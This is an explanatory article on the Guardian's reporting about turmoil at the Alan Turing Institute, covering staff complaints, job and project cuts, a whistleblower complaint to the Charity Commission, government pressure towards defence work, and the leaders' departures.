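# The Guardian's reporting on turmoil at the Alan Turing Institute

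## The institute and what the Guardian reported

The Alan Turing Institute, founded in 2015 and named after the British mathematician and computing pioneer, is the UK's national centre for research on data science and artificial intelligence (AI). It is a registered charity with headquarters in the British Library in London, and it gets most of its income from government. From March 2024 to October 2026, the Guardian, a British daily newspaper, published a series of reports on turmoil at the institute. Staff objected to senior appointments, then to job cuts, and then took a whistleblower complaint to the charity regulator. A cabinet minister pressed the institute to concentrate on defence, and the chief executive and the chair both left. Most recently, *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (Times Higher Education, 30 November 2026) reported that reviewers had found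 "positive progress" on value for taxpayers' money.

### Structure and funding

David Cameron's government set up the institute in 2015 as a national centre for data science. The institute added AI to its remit two years later on a government recommendation, according to *Alan Turing Institute*, its profile on the academic writing website The Conversation. Its founders were five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick) and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder. Eight more universities joined in 2018: Birmingham, Bristol, Exeter, Leeds, Manchester, Newcastle, Queen Mary and Southampton. These eight are partners rather than legal members, as the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* lists only EPSRC and the five founding universities as members. A looser network included 65 universities by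 then.

The institute is legally both a charity and a company. Its charitable object is education for the public benefit "in the fields of data sciences", which does not mention AI or defence. A charity can spend its money only on its objects, so work for the military or the intelligence agencies has to qualify as research or education of that kind. This has not been much of an obstacle. Well before the dispute, the institute had partnerships with the Ministry of Defence, the ministry's science laboratory and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It later added one with MI5, the domestic security service.

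The figures in the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* indicate how much the institute depends on the state.

| Year to 31 March | Total income | Government grants | Government contracts | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £37.27m | £18.95m | £2.86m | £31.69m |
| 2022 | £51.07m | £34.97m | £2.67m | £39.31m |
| 2023 | £52.45m | £32.13m | £5.63m | £47.27m |
| 2024 | £45.04m | £21.87m | £9.02m | £52.99m |
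| 2025 | £48.97m | £24.16m | £12.94m | £58.13m |

Grants and contracts together made up about 76% of the institute's income in the year to March 2025. Contracts, where a public body pays for a particular piece of work, rose from about 5% of income in 2022 to 26% in 2025. The institute spent roughly £8m more than it took in during the year to March 2024, and £9m more the year after. It had run surpluses in the three years before that, so the deficits alone don't prove a crisis, but they are the background to the job cuts that began in late 2024.

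The £100m mentioned in nearly every news story is a five-year grant that the chancellor announced in the March 2024 budget, according to *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced* by UKRI, the parent body of EPSRC. That averages £20m a year. Some press reports got the period wrong. Technology Magazine's *Alan Turing Institute Faces Backlash Over Defence AI Push*, for instance, says the institute receives £100m "annually" from the Treasury, which would be about twice its entire income. The institute valued the grant partly because it was its first multi-year core funding since 2015.

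### Turing 2.0 and the people in charge of it

In March 2023 the institute announced Turing 2.0, a strategy to do fewer things. The institute said its earlier work had been too diffuse, with programmes sometimes cut off from one another, and that short-term core funding had held it back. From the start, the strategy's three "grand challenges" were health, the environment and sustainability, and defence and security. The institute would also continue its training, its advice to government and its basic research on AI methods.

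Jean Innes became chief executive in July 2023, some months after the strategy came out, and had to carry it out. According to the Alan Turing Institute, she trained as a scientist and worked at the property website Rightmove and at Amazon before becoming director of transformation and strategy at Faculty, a British AI company. Doug Gurr had chaired the board since July 2022. Innes and Gurr were the leaders staff complained about in 2024 and 2025. Staff first complained when the institute recruited four new directors of science and innovation, all of them men, to deliver Turing 2.0.

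### Who can press the institute to change

The trustees, who make up the board, are legally responsible for the institute. They set the strategy, approve the budget and oversee risk, while the chief executive and her team handle daily management. Each founder member has a right to one trustee and may propose a shortlist, but the board makes the appointment. There must be at least as many independent trustees as founders' nominees. The chair must be an independent trustee and has the casting vote in a deadlock. A simple majority of the board can remove the chair, and ministers have no vote in any of these decisions.

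These rules date from February 2024 and are a product of outside pressure. The institute's main funder is EPSRC, part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes government research money. A panel reviewed the institute's first five years for EPSRC and backed another five years of funding, with conditions on governance and operations. EPSRC summarised these conditions in UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. In her response to the panel, which EPSRC (2024) published with its report, Innes wrote that the institute had significantly updated its constitutional documents in line with what EPSRC and the panel required, which suggests that the funder has considerable power over the charity.

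UKRI used the same leverage again two years later. Its statement on a further review, *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, set September 2026 as the date for a new plan, which independent assessors would then judge. But its influence over the institute is limited. When an anonymous whistleblower wrote to UKRI, it passed the matter to the institute's own whistleblowing team instead of investigating. According to its spokesperson in *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025), a report by the charity trade publication Civil Society, this was because the institute is an independent legal entity.

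The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Peter Kyle led from July 2024 to September 2025, oversees UKRI. Kyle could not give the institute orders. When he wrote to Gurr in July 2025 to ask for a turn towards defence, he acknowledged that the institute was independent and based his case on its "current reliance on public funding" (quoted in Villegas, 2025, *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*). Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for DSIT in the House of Lords that November, described the letter as "proposing a set of changes" (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *Alan Turing Institute*). That description is legally accurate, but it is hard to turn down a proposal from the source of three-quarters of your income.

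The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, oversees whether trustees are meeting their legal duties. It has no say over what the institute researches. It can assess a complaint, open a compliance case, give trustees formal advice, or go further and start a statutory inquiry, its formal legal investigation of a charity. It took all of these steps with the institute except the inquiry.

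### The Guardian's reports

This account draws on official records and other outlets, not on the text of the Guardian's articles. The journalist Dan Milmo wrote most of the paper's coverage of the dispute, and the main reports are described below.

- 11 March 2024: Staff spoke out after the institute gave four men top roles, in a letter with about 180 signatures.
- 17 October 2024: The institute began a redundancy consultation, the process UK employers follow before cutting jobs, which covered around 140 of its 440 staff.
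- 11 December 2024: Staff warned that redundancies would put the institute at risk, in a letter to the board that 93 of them signed.
- 4 July 2025: Kyle demanded an overhaul of the institute.
- 10 August 2025: Staff complained to the Charity Commission about the institute's internal culture.
- 4 September 2025: Innes resigned.
- 26 March 2026: The Charity Commission warned the institute about its legal duties.
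- 3 April 2026: The institute heard from UKRI that it had to make "significant" changes.
- 10 October 2026: George Williamson, Innes's permanent successor, said in an interview with Milmo that the UK should not depend solely on AI that others could switch off, as Stan (2026), in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*, recounts.

### What other newsrooms had

Politico reported Kyle's letter on 3 July 2025, a day before the Guardian, and Villegas, writing in the Scottish political magazine Holyrood, credits Politico with the story. Politico and the Guardian covered the staff letter of December 2024 on the same day. Politico's article, whose headline referred to "open revolt", also mentioned an internal review at the institute that had reportedly reached similar conclusions.

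In other cases the news was also public from other sources. The institute announced Innes's departure on 4 September 2025, the day of the Guardian's report. UKRI published a statement on the 2026 review, and the technology news site UKTN reported on the review on 2 April in *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026), the day before the Guardian did.

The Guardian's list omits an important episode. In March 2025 Innes gave the Financial Times an interview about cutting back the institute's projects, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. She wanted "a big strategic shift" to a small number of problems. An extract on Slashdot, a site where readers post technology news, includes the same quotation and adds that the institute would shut or offload almost a quarter of its 101 current initiatives. A month later its chief scientist,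 Mark Girolami, spoke of taking forward just 22 projects out of 104, according to the BBC. These figures are hard to reconcile, because dropping a quarter of 101 projects would leave about 75. Many of the others may have been due to finish soon anyway, or the plan may have become harsher within weeks, so quoting either figure alone could mislead.

The Guardian's report of the August 2025 complaint is the earliest, by a day. The BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse* quotes directly from its own copy of the complaint, which arrived in an email from "concerned staff members". The Charity Commission also confirmed to the BBC that it was assessing concerns about the institute. The two news reports and the regulator's confirmation are evidence that the complaint exists, but they do not establish that its allegations are true. The BBC was told at the time that the institute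 had not seen the document or been notified of it by the regulator.

The trade press relied on the Guardian much more heavily. Civil Society, on 12 August 2025, cited the paper for the complaint, the figure of around 50 staff at risk of redundancy that summer, and the earlier letter to the board. It added its own reporting, including UKRI's explanation for not investigating. Its follow-up three weeks later, *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025), repeated the redundancy figure and the staff letter, again citing the Guardian. It also repeated the August statement that Kyle had written to Gurr "last month", which was no longer true by September. Charity Times' *Charity Commission considers complaint from Alan Turing Institute whistleblowers* attributed the staff's claims only to "reports", without naming any paper, but was careful to state that the regulator's assessment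 was at an early stage and was not a statutory inquiry.

The figure of 50 appears in several places, but both Civil Society articles took it from the Guardian, so they add no new evidence for it. (The BBC wrote more loosely of moves to cut "dozens" of jobs.) Repeating other outlets' reporting can also introduce errors. Faragher (2025), in *Alan Turing Institute faces toxic culture accusations*, drew on both the Guardian and The Times for the personnel managers' magazine Personnel Today. She described a single 2024 letter in which around 180 staff declared no confidence in the leadership after the appointment of four men. She seems to have combined two letters, the one about diversity and the appointments that around 180 staff signed in March 2024 and the declaration of no confidence that 93 people signed in December.

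## The staff's case and the leadership's reply

In March 2024, staff began by questioning how the institute recruited its senior scientists. By August 2025, some were telling the charity regulator that the institute might collapse. The leadership's reply hardly changed in that time. It said the institute had to focus on fewer things to have more effect, and that such a large change was bound to be difficult.

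### The March 2024 letter

More than 180 people signed the first letter, which went to Innes, the chief operating officer Jonathan Atkins and the chief scientist Mark Girolami. The institute had just appointed four male academics to lead its work on health, sustainability, fundamental research, and defence and national security. The signatories were objecting to a wider pattern: the leadership level they referred to had 13 men and six women, in a workforce that was 53% male. According to Personnel Today, which credits the Guardian for the letter, they did not want to undermine the four men's achievements and looked forward to working with them.

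They wanted to know what the institute did to attract applicants from under-represented groups, and how gender-diverse its shortlists for the four posts had been. The shortlists matter because four appointments are too few to prove much. If four people were picked at random from a pool that was 68% male, like the existing leadership, all four would be men about one time in five. Innes's published reply gave no shortlist figures. She said the institute appointed people "through free and fair competition and on the basis of merit" and that she welcomed discussion about what more it could do.

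The institute's equality strategy and action plan covered 2021–2024, according to the *Equality, diversity and inclusion annual report* (Riaz, 2025). The *Annual Report 2024-25* (The Alan Turing Institute, 2025) lists delivering an updated strategy as a task for 2025–26, so the replacement was still outstanding a year after the letter.

### Redundancies and the letter of no confidence

The redundancy consultation that the Guardian reported in October 2024 put about 140 of 440 staff at risk, nearly a third. Far fewer lost their jobs through redundancy over the following months. The Alan Turing Institute made termination payments to 13 people in the year to March 2025, compared with nine the year before, and set aside £166,049 for staff who already had notice of compulsory redundancy. Average staff numbers fell only slightly, from 438 to 433. These figures probably understate the losses, because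 people who leave late in the year barely lower an annual average, and those who resign or reach the end of their contracts may get no termination payment.

In December 2024, 93 staff, about a fifth of the workforce, wrote to the board to say they had no confidence in the executive leadership and to ask the board to intervene. The business news site BusinessCloud lists their concerns as governance, transparency, diversity, strategic direction and the coming redundancies. It's hard to tell what the other four-fifths thought, because signing such a letter during a redundancy round was risky.

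In a House of Lords debate in May 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Science and Innovation* (2025), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones quoted the letter. He said staff had written of a "catastrophic decline in trust" and had questioned whether the institute was viable. Lord Vallance, the science minister, did not dispute this. He said an earlier review had found the institute spread too thinly, that repositioning it involved "a lot of current upheaval", and that the institute was handling the matter internally. When another peer asked what oversight DSIT had, Vallance accepted that government, as a funder, had "a clear responsibility" to ensure the institute was well run.

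### How many projects the institute cut

Press reports described the cuts both as ending almost a quarter of 101 initiatives and as keeping only 22 of 104 projects. Both descriptions fit the same plan. Fudzilla's *Turing Institute axes quarter of projects* (2025), a technology news item that draws on Innes's Financial Times interview, gives a fuller breakdown.

| Outcome, April 2025 | Projects |
|---|---|
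| Closed | 21 |
| Completed | 49 |
| Moved elsewhere | 4 |
| Undecided | 5 |
| Kept | 22 |
| Total | 101 |

The 21 closures and four transfers add up to 25 of 101 projects, which is the "almost a quarter" in Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*. The 22 projects Girolami mentioned are the ones the institute kept. The 49 projects it was completing account for most of the difference between the two descriptions. His total of 104 is unexplained, but three extra projects barely change the proportions.

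The severity of the cuts depends largely on whether those 49 projects ended on schedule, which the published counts don't show. If they did, the institute stopped or gave away 25 pieces of work. If managers ended many of them early, the figure could be as high as 74.

The Alan Turing Institute says it eventually closed, spun out or completed 78 projects. If the total was still 101, that includes four of the five projects that had been undecided. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* presents the 78 as a result of Kyle's letter, and the technology news site The Stack draws a similar connection. The dates don't support this, because the institute had already decided what to do with 74 projects by early April 2025, three months before Kyle wrote. For most of these cuts, the staff's dispute was therefore with their own leaders and the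 Turing 2.0 strategy.

Faragher reported that the closed projects included research on online safety, housing and health inequality. Innes wrote in the annual report that the decisions were "no reflection on the quality of the work". Some university partners may have objected to the cuts. In September 2025 a parliamentarian asked ministers about claims that universities were threatening to sue over cancelled partnerships. The reply, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, was that the institute is an independent legal entity. The question is evidence that such claims were circulating, but not that they were true.

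After reviewing its science projects, the institute reviewed its operational teams. The Guardian reported that around 50 staff were at risk of redundancy by the summer of 2025. The BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* recounts that in August, Gurr and Innes told staff to expect more departures, either through redundancy or because contracts would not be renewed. The number at risk of redundancy therefore does not include everyone who stood to lose their job.

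### The August 2025 complaint

The complaint to the Charity Commission summarised eight issues, and news reports describe several of them. The whistleblowers withheld their names, citing "a well-founded fear of retaliation". Their anonymity makes their claims harder to test, but readers can compare some of them with the institute's accounts.

The BBC quotes the whistleblowers as saying that delivery failures, unstable governance and a lack of transparency had alarmed public and private funders, and that the institute might lose its £100m government grant and could then collapse. The accounts support the claim that losing the grant could lead to collapse. The core grant brought in £17.8m in 2024–25, enough for roughly a year of operating costs, which the trustees put at £9.2m for six months. Free reserves of £11.1m would have lasted about seven months. But Kyle had raised only the possibility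 of a funding review the following year, not an immediate withdrawal. In December 2025 the trustees expected to have adequate resources for at least another year, and the auditor found no material uncertainty about that.

The evidence that funders were alarmed is weaker. EPSRC had attached conditions to its support, and Kyle's letter clearly showed concern. Income from strategic and other research partners fell from £11.4m to £9.5m, but this could be because partners lost confidence or because grants ended. The accounts also show that EPSRC reclaimed £837,579 from one award. They give no reason, and funders often reclaim unspent money.

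**Spending.** In the BBC's summary, staff accused the leadership of misusing public funds. The wording it quotes is narrower: spending decisions "lack transparency, measurable outcomes, and evidence of trustee oversight". That is a charge of poor financial control, which is serious for a charity's trustees but different from dishonesty. The auditor, Crowe, gave the accounts a clean opinion in December 2025, after reading board minutes and the institute's correspondence with the Charity Commission. This is decent evidence that the accounts are accurate, but it doesn't show that the institute spent the money well, which was the staff's concern.

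The Alan Turing Institute says that its board met regularly and that an audit committee challenged executives over the budget. In June 2024 the board approved a policy that delegated all day-to-day decisions to the chief executive. Such delegation is ordinary in a charity of this size, though it may help explain why staff saw little of the trustees. The Stack, citing the Guardian, reports that the whistleblowers accused the trustees of failing to provide direction or ensure accountability.

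**Culture.** The whistleblowers described an internal culture "defined by fear and defensiveness". The public documents provide little evidence on this point. The trustees received analysis of staff surveys during the year, but the annual report doesn't include the results. The best support for the allegation is the December letter, which 93 people signed, and the internal review that had reportedly reached similar conclusions. These are evidence of widespread distrust and low morale, but they don't establish that managers retaliated against anyone, and the published extracts of the complaint include no specific case.

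Staff said they had already raised their concerns with the leadership, including Gurr, and that "no meaningful action" had followed. The leadership knew about the concerns, since the two letters had gone to the executives and the board. Whether it took meaningful action is a matter of judgement. The institute was changing a great deal in 2025, but staff were complaining about much of that change.

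### The leadership's defence

Innes argued that the institute had to modernise because AI had advanced enormously since the government founded it as a data science centre. In the annual report she wrote that the "crucial lesson" of its first ten years was the need to focus, and that a few large projects could achieve things that a hundred separate ones could not. The institute's spokesperson told The Stack that it would reinvest in its new priorities and should do research that companies and individual universities could not or would not do.

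This argument had considerable outside support. The board had set the strategy in line with EPSRC's funding conditions, and the review behind those conditions had found a "clear need" for governance and leadership to evolve. Some staff agreed with part of the diagnosis, and Faragher reports that they blamed the institute's blurred focus on its large number of academic stakeholders. Much of the dispute was therefore about how the leaders carried out the change and whether they were the right people to do it.

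Fudzilla reports that Innes also insisted the overhaul was not about budget cuts. This is only partly convincing. Saving money may not have been the purpose of the overhaul, but the institute was counting on the savings. It still had its £100m grant and hoped to raise another £100m from public and private sources. However, it ran a £9.2m deficit in 2024–25, which its annual report attributes to starting new projects while the old ones were still running. The report forecasts that the project review and the restructuring of operational teams will return the institute to surplus.

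As evidence that focusing on fewer projects works, the Alan Turing Institute points to research such as Aardvark, a weather forecasting system that runs on a desktop computer and roughly matches the accuracy of the US weather service's global model. Another team built a language model that answers health queries and is small enough to run on a laptop. A third developed an automated method for making digital replicas of hearts and applied it to data from more than 55,000 people. These are real achievements, though University of Cambridge researchers led the work on Aardvark. They don't yet show that dropping 78 projects made the institute more effective, and the institute was aiming for "impact at scale" only from 2026–27.

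The leaders said less about the treatment of staff. Innes acknowledged in March 2025 that such processes are "really unsettling", and later praised her colleagues' professionalism. In August she and Gurr wrote to staff that recent months had been challenging and that they believed in "a culture of openness and accountability". The letter linked to the whistleblowing guidelines but did not respond directly to the allegations about culture, according to the BBC. Innes and Gurr also said they had not seen the complaint, which would have made a detailed answer difficult. The whistleblowers called the letter "performative".

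Gurr went further in October 2025, after Innes had announced her departure. In an interview for the BBC's *Turing AI Institute boss denies accusations of 'toxic internal culture'*, he said there was "no substance" to the accusations. He sympathised with staff who had been through a "tough" period but did not apologise, and he called the institute "match fit". The whistleblowers, who still worked there, told the BBC that the institute's reputation was "in tatters" and that the new chapter was "the same words under a new heading".

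Other staff wanted the board to go too. One employee told Times Higher Education (*UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, 2025) that Innes's resignation would not be enough, because some trustees and executives had been in post for years before she arrived. The annual report partly supports this. Some trustees were due to finish six-year terms in 2026, so they had joined about three years before Innes, but the board had also gained three new members between November 2024 and June 2025.

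### Who investigated the earlier complaint

Before the August complaint, UKRI, the institute's funder, had received an anonymous whistleblowing complaint about the institute. UKRI said it had only passed the complaint on to the institute's own whistleblowing team. The institute told Civil Society that an independent investigation of the complaint had found no concerns, which readers could easily take to mean that UKRI had cleared it. Charity Times added to the confusion by printing the institute's account without attributing it.

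Both statements can be true. In a written answer of 16 September 2025, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Vallance confirmed UKRI's account and added that UKRI had later received "the response to an independent review of that complaint". He was replying to a question about concerns staff had raised in December 2024, which suggests the complaint dates from around then. A review therefore did take place, but Vallance, UKRI and the institute did not name the reviewer in these statements or explain who had chosen or paid for the review.

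The institute most likely commissioned the review. Its whistleblowing procedure allows it to ask independent investigators for help. The audit and risk committee, which had two trustee members, then discusses the outcome with members of the executive team. If the institute followed that procedure, executives discussed a complaint that may have been about them or their close colleagues, although the policy promises to manage conflicts of interest. Employers commonly hire outside investigators, and the results can be honest, but an unpublished report by an unnamed reviewer is much weaker evidence than a finding by the funder or the regulator would be. The claim that the review found no concerns also rests on the institute's word alone, as Vallance did not mention the result.

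In October Gurr made a broader claim, telling the BBC that "every single one" of the concerns had been independently investigated and that "we've not found any substance". He did not name the third party that investigated them. In mid-August the institute had not seen the complaint to the Charity Commission. Either someone completed a second investigation within about eleven weeks, or Gurr was relying on the earlier review and treating the new allegations as repeats of the old ones. The Charity Commission was still examining the institute when he gave the interview.

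## The government's case for a defence focus and the objections

Kyle wrote to Gurr at the start of July 2025, after the institute had decided what to do with most of its old projects. Defence and security had been one of the institute's three grand challenges since 2023, and Kyle now wanted it to be the top priority.

### Kyle's letter

Several newsrooms quoted the letter at length. Kyle's main points were:

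- The institute should "prioritise its defence, national security and sovereign capabilities", as the BBC quotes him. Sovereign capabilities are AI that the UK can build, run and control without depending on foreign suppliers.
- Its non-defence work "would need to be reoriented to support this renewed focus", according to Computer Weekly.
- It should do research that companies and individual universities could not or would not do, and the results should help the government's missions.
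- Its executives needed "a relevant background and sector knowledge to lead this transition", in the words Villegas quotes.
- It should keep getting the money it needed for its reforms. But further investment would depend on "delivery of the vision", and the government might review the institute's longer-term funding in 2026.

Kyle also promised that defence and security bodies would maintain their current research funding for three years, place more of their own staff in the institute and give it new problems to work on. The three-year commitment was valuable to a charity that blamed some of its troubles on short-term funding. However, Kyle wanted more defence work without offering more defence money, so the institute would probably have to cut other work to fund some of it.

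Accounts differ on how much of the institute Kyle wanted to turn over to defence. The BBC paraphrased him as wanting AI for national security at "the core" of its activities, but in the sentence quoted in UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025), defence projects form "a core", which leaves room for others. Alex Chalmers, an editor at the magazine Works in Progress, went further, writing on the opinion site UnHerd (2025) that Kyle had told the institute to shut most of its research programmes. Kyle's word was "reoriented", though it's hard to see how anyone could reorient a project on heart disease, for example, towards national security without ending it.

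Some of the press presented the letter as a threat to withdraw the institute's funding. HR Grapevine's *‘No substance’* (2025) describes Kyle as "threatening to withdraw £100m". Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) more cautiously reported the threat as a claim by employees. In the quoted passages, Kyle raised a review and attached a condition to future investment, but did not say he would withdraw anything. The £100m figure is also too high. At about £20m a year from 2024, the institute would have received some £40m of the grant by spring 2026, so a review that year could have put at most about £60m at risk. "Longer-term" might equally have meant whatever was to follow the grant in 2029.

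Still, the letter put the institute under heavy pressure. Feryal Clark, a junior minister at DSIT, described it mildly, telling the Commons that Kyle had "proposed a shift" in the institute's remit, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025). By September, in another answer on Parallel Parliament, Lord Vallance wrote that the government was working with UKRI and the institute "to deliver on SoS' vision" (the secretary of state's), which suggests the shift was more than a proposal. Chalmers doubted that Kyle could have carried out a threat. On his reading of a 2017 law, ministers cannot interfere in funding decisions once they have approved UKRI's strategy, and the strategy then in force ran until 2027.

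### The argument for putting defence first

DSIT's public argument was mostly about value for money. Its spokesperson told Times Higher Education that the institute was "heavily reliant on public funding", so it was fair for the government to have some input. Vallance added that the institute still had to move from a broad portfolio to "a more focused model". UKRI's reviewers later shared the concern, rating the institute's value for money "not yet satisfactory" in 2026, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'*. This is a good argument for asking the institute to show results and drop weak projects, but not for favouring defence over health or climate work, which also benefits taxpayers.

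The case for defence in particular came from the Strategic Defence Review, which the government published in June 2025. The government accepted all 62 of its recommendations, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Changing Face of UK Defence and Security*, a law firm's summary. The reviewers wanted a force in which crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft make up only 20% and control the rest. Another 40% would be reusable systems, such as drones that survive repeated missions, and the last 40% would be consumables such as missiles and shells. Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) gives the review's core vision as a "leading tech-enabled defence power" by 2035. According to the BBC, one use the reviewers had in mind was AI that listens for Russian submarines. The government wanted its national AI institute to do more of the research behind such systems.

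The armed forces have been slow to use the AI they already have. Chalmers quotes a parliamentary committee that found "few examples" of defence AI getting past small-scale experiments. He takes this as a reason to move research out of the Ministry of Defence and into a well-funded institute. But if the problem is getting working systems into service, more research won't fix it. Kyle's offer to place more defence staff in the institute might help a little, because researchers would work alongside the people who will use the results.

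Kyle's third argument, about research that others cannot or will not do, applies to some military problems. Much of the data is secret, and a university department can't easily give students access to it. The institute already had suitable centres, including one for defence AI research and one for cyber defence. But plenty of companies are keen to sell AI to the military, so this argument doesn't obviously favour defence over, say, public health.

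One of those companies, the American data company Palantir, supported Kyle. Louis Mosley, who runs its UK arm, told the BBC that the shift was a good idea because the country was in "an AI arms race against our adversaries". Palantir has supplied software to the UK's armed forces and stands to gain if they buy more AI, so his endorsement counts for little as independent evidence. But the company's interests don't match Kyle's plan exactly, because the UK would need American suppliers less if it did build sovereign capabilities.

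The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, called that July for the government to go further. According to UKTN, it wanted a new board, a chief executive with defence experience, and an institute "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up". The institute had worked with the Ministry of Defence and GCHQ for years, so the think tank's report was wrong to accuse it of ignoring defence. Even Chalmers, who is scathing about most of the institute's research, writes that people who work in AI respect its defence team more than the rest.

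### The institute's answer

On 14 August 2025, Chalmers wrote that the institute had decided to ignore the letter, and that Innes and Gurr had told staff they had no plans to change its focus. The next day Innes and Gurr published a reply to Kyle, agreeing to "step up" work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities. They called this "our duty" at a time of national need.

According to The Stack, Innes and Gurr had already set up a working group of senior government officials and institute staff, which had chosen its first areas of work and would meet regularly. Kyle had asked for executives with a relevant background. The two offered much less, promising stronger relationships with the defence and security world "at executive and board level". Innes announced her resignation three weeks later.

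The reply also said that environment and health work would continue where it could support "the government's missions and the interests of our philanthropic and private funders", so research that served neither had no guarantee of continuing.

Horton (2025) reports in *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* that in October the institute announced a new programme in the same three areas as before, each with its own "high-impact missions". One new mission was to protect energy, transport and other essential services from cyber attacks. The board also commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former Royal Air Force commander, to advise it on defence work together with a group of defence and security experts, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute appoints RAF officer amid defence rebrand* (2025).

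### Is one focus too narrow?

An employee who had consulted colleagues told Times Higher Education that a single focus was "too narrow" for a national institute, because AI is useful for many other national priorities. Lord Clement-Jones, who had quoted the staff's letter in the Lords, welcomed some defence work but called it "extraordinary" to make defence "virtually the exclusive domain" of the institute.

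The government denied this. In a Lords debate on 3 September, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), Vallance listed defence, climate and healthcare as missions the institute would serve. In the May debate, his example of its recent work was the Aardvark weather model, which is environmental research. The October programme also kept all three areas, so it was an exaggeration to call the defence focus "exclusive".

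The objection is stronger if it is about money. After Innes resigned, Gurr and other leaders reportedly told staff that health and environment work might continue on non-government funding, and later that the institute had to focus on the government's priorities. In 2024–25 the institute had only about £12m of income that did not come from government grants or contracts, and that had to cover much else. At the end of October a parliamentarian asked what would stop the new cyber-defence programme from drawing funds away from other research. Baroness Lloyd replied two weeks later, in an answer published on Parallel Parliament, that defence was one of three grand challenges, but she offered no protection for the budgets of the other two.

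Christian de Vartavan, an associate of the parliamentary group on AI, proposes in Lib Dem Voice's *The UK Government must rethink its AI R&D* that the government fund a separate defence AI body and leave the institute to its civil work. He argues that defence research needs security clearances and special facilities that a civil institute lacks. But his list of bodies already doing such work includes the institute's defence research centre, which suggests that the institute can meet these requirements. A separate body would protect the civil research better, but it would cost more and take time to build.

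### Who would advise on ethics and regulation?

Clement-Jones's other worry was that the UK would lose a source of "dispassionate advice" on the ethical use of AI. He wanted the institute to be the "powerhouse" that advised government on regulation, and thought it would be very hard to rebuild that role later. The role showed signs of shrinking. Both co-directors of the institute's public policy programme had left by September 2025. When a parliamentarian asked whether the programme would close, Vallance replied, according to Parallel Parliament, that the institute was handling its consultations internally. Times Higher Education reports an allegation that the institute's leaders told staff that ministers had no interest in "digital society and policy".

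In May Vallance had said that the AI Standards Hub and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, both at the institute, would continue to give advice. The government also has the AI Security Institute, which tests new models for dangers, but its job is narrower and it is part of the government it advises.

Vallance more or less conceded this in the September debate. When a peer asked about companies that use AI to make digital clones of their employees, he said such questions were "beyond what happens inside government", which was why the work the institute had started on them was important. He was pleased that many of the people who led that work were moving to academic posts. They can keep publishing there and may feel freer to criticise ministers. But no national body will have the job of advising ministers and regulators, who will have to find these researchers one at a time if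 they want advice.

The independence of the institute's advice was already debatable, given where its money came from. In *Ten years of Turing* (2025), a set of slides looking back on the institute, a Cambridge academic complained of "noisy side channels from government undermining research independence". That is one person's impression, but if it's right, ministers had been pressuring the institute well before Kyle wrote to it.

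### Was defence a cover for bad management?

Clement-Jones said in September that a defence focus wasn't "inherently problematic", but he objected to using it as "cover for broader institutional failure". On this view, the institute's real problem was its management, and a new mission let the government look decisive without addressing that problem.

The government could fairly reply that ministers did not ignore the management. Kyle asked for new leaders in the same letter, and Vallance could point to the changes that had followed EPSRC's five-year review. But Kyle asked for executives who knew the defence sector, and that knowledge wouldn't show whether they could run an institute where 93 staff had declared no confidence in the leadership. The defence review gave Kyle a separate reason to want the defence focus, and none of this establishes that he meant it as a cover.

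### Did the institute bring this on itself?

Chalmers has a less sympathetic explanation for the institute's decline. He argues that it was slow to see the importance of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and that it often got lost in political arguments about ethics. It also spent money on subjects such as online safety and health inequality. He says staff complained to the Charity Commission because they were aggrieved at losing their projects.

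He cites very little evidence for this. He mentions "extensive criticism from researchers and former staff" but names none of them, and he gives no example of a project that failed or a warning the institute should have given. The committee report he quotes is about the Ministry of Defence. His claim that EPSRC was worried about the institute's governance is better supported, but governance is a separate issue from the quality of its research.

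Better evidence, at least on language models, comes from a 2023 Tony Blair Institute report quoted in *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), a critical essay. According to the report, official advisers missed both transformers, the design on which modern language models are built, and the models themselves "until ChatGPT was headline news". This criticism covers the government's whole system of advice, so the Alan Turing Institute deserves only part of the blame. Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague criticised the institute more directly in June 2023, in what looks like the same report. They wrote that it had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge" and that the government should wind down the institute's functions and fund a new laboratory, according to Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation new national AI laboratory*.

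The timing of the institute's Turing 2.0 strategy is consistent with the criticism that the institute was slow. The strategy named large language models as a key area, according to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute launches data science and AI strategy*, but it came out in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT.

The claim that the research had little effect is much weaker. The five-year review panel found "strong evidence" of "high-quality and impactful research", as quoted in EPSRC's *Alan Turing Institute QQR Final Report* (2024), and thought the institute's work added to what other UK researchers were doing. The quotation comes from the institute's response to the panel, which naturally picked out the praise, but the panel also strongly criticised the institute's governance and had no obvious reason to flatter its science. The fairest reading of the evidence is probably that the institute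 did good research on health and weather but missed the biggest development in its field.

Whether the dropped projects were marginal depends on what a national institute is for. Parliament passed a major act on online safety in 2023, so the government evidently thought the subject mattered. Chalmers may be right that others could do that research just as well, but he doesn't compare the projects with similar work elsewhere, as he would need to do to show this.

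## What the official reviews found and who left

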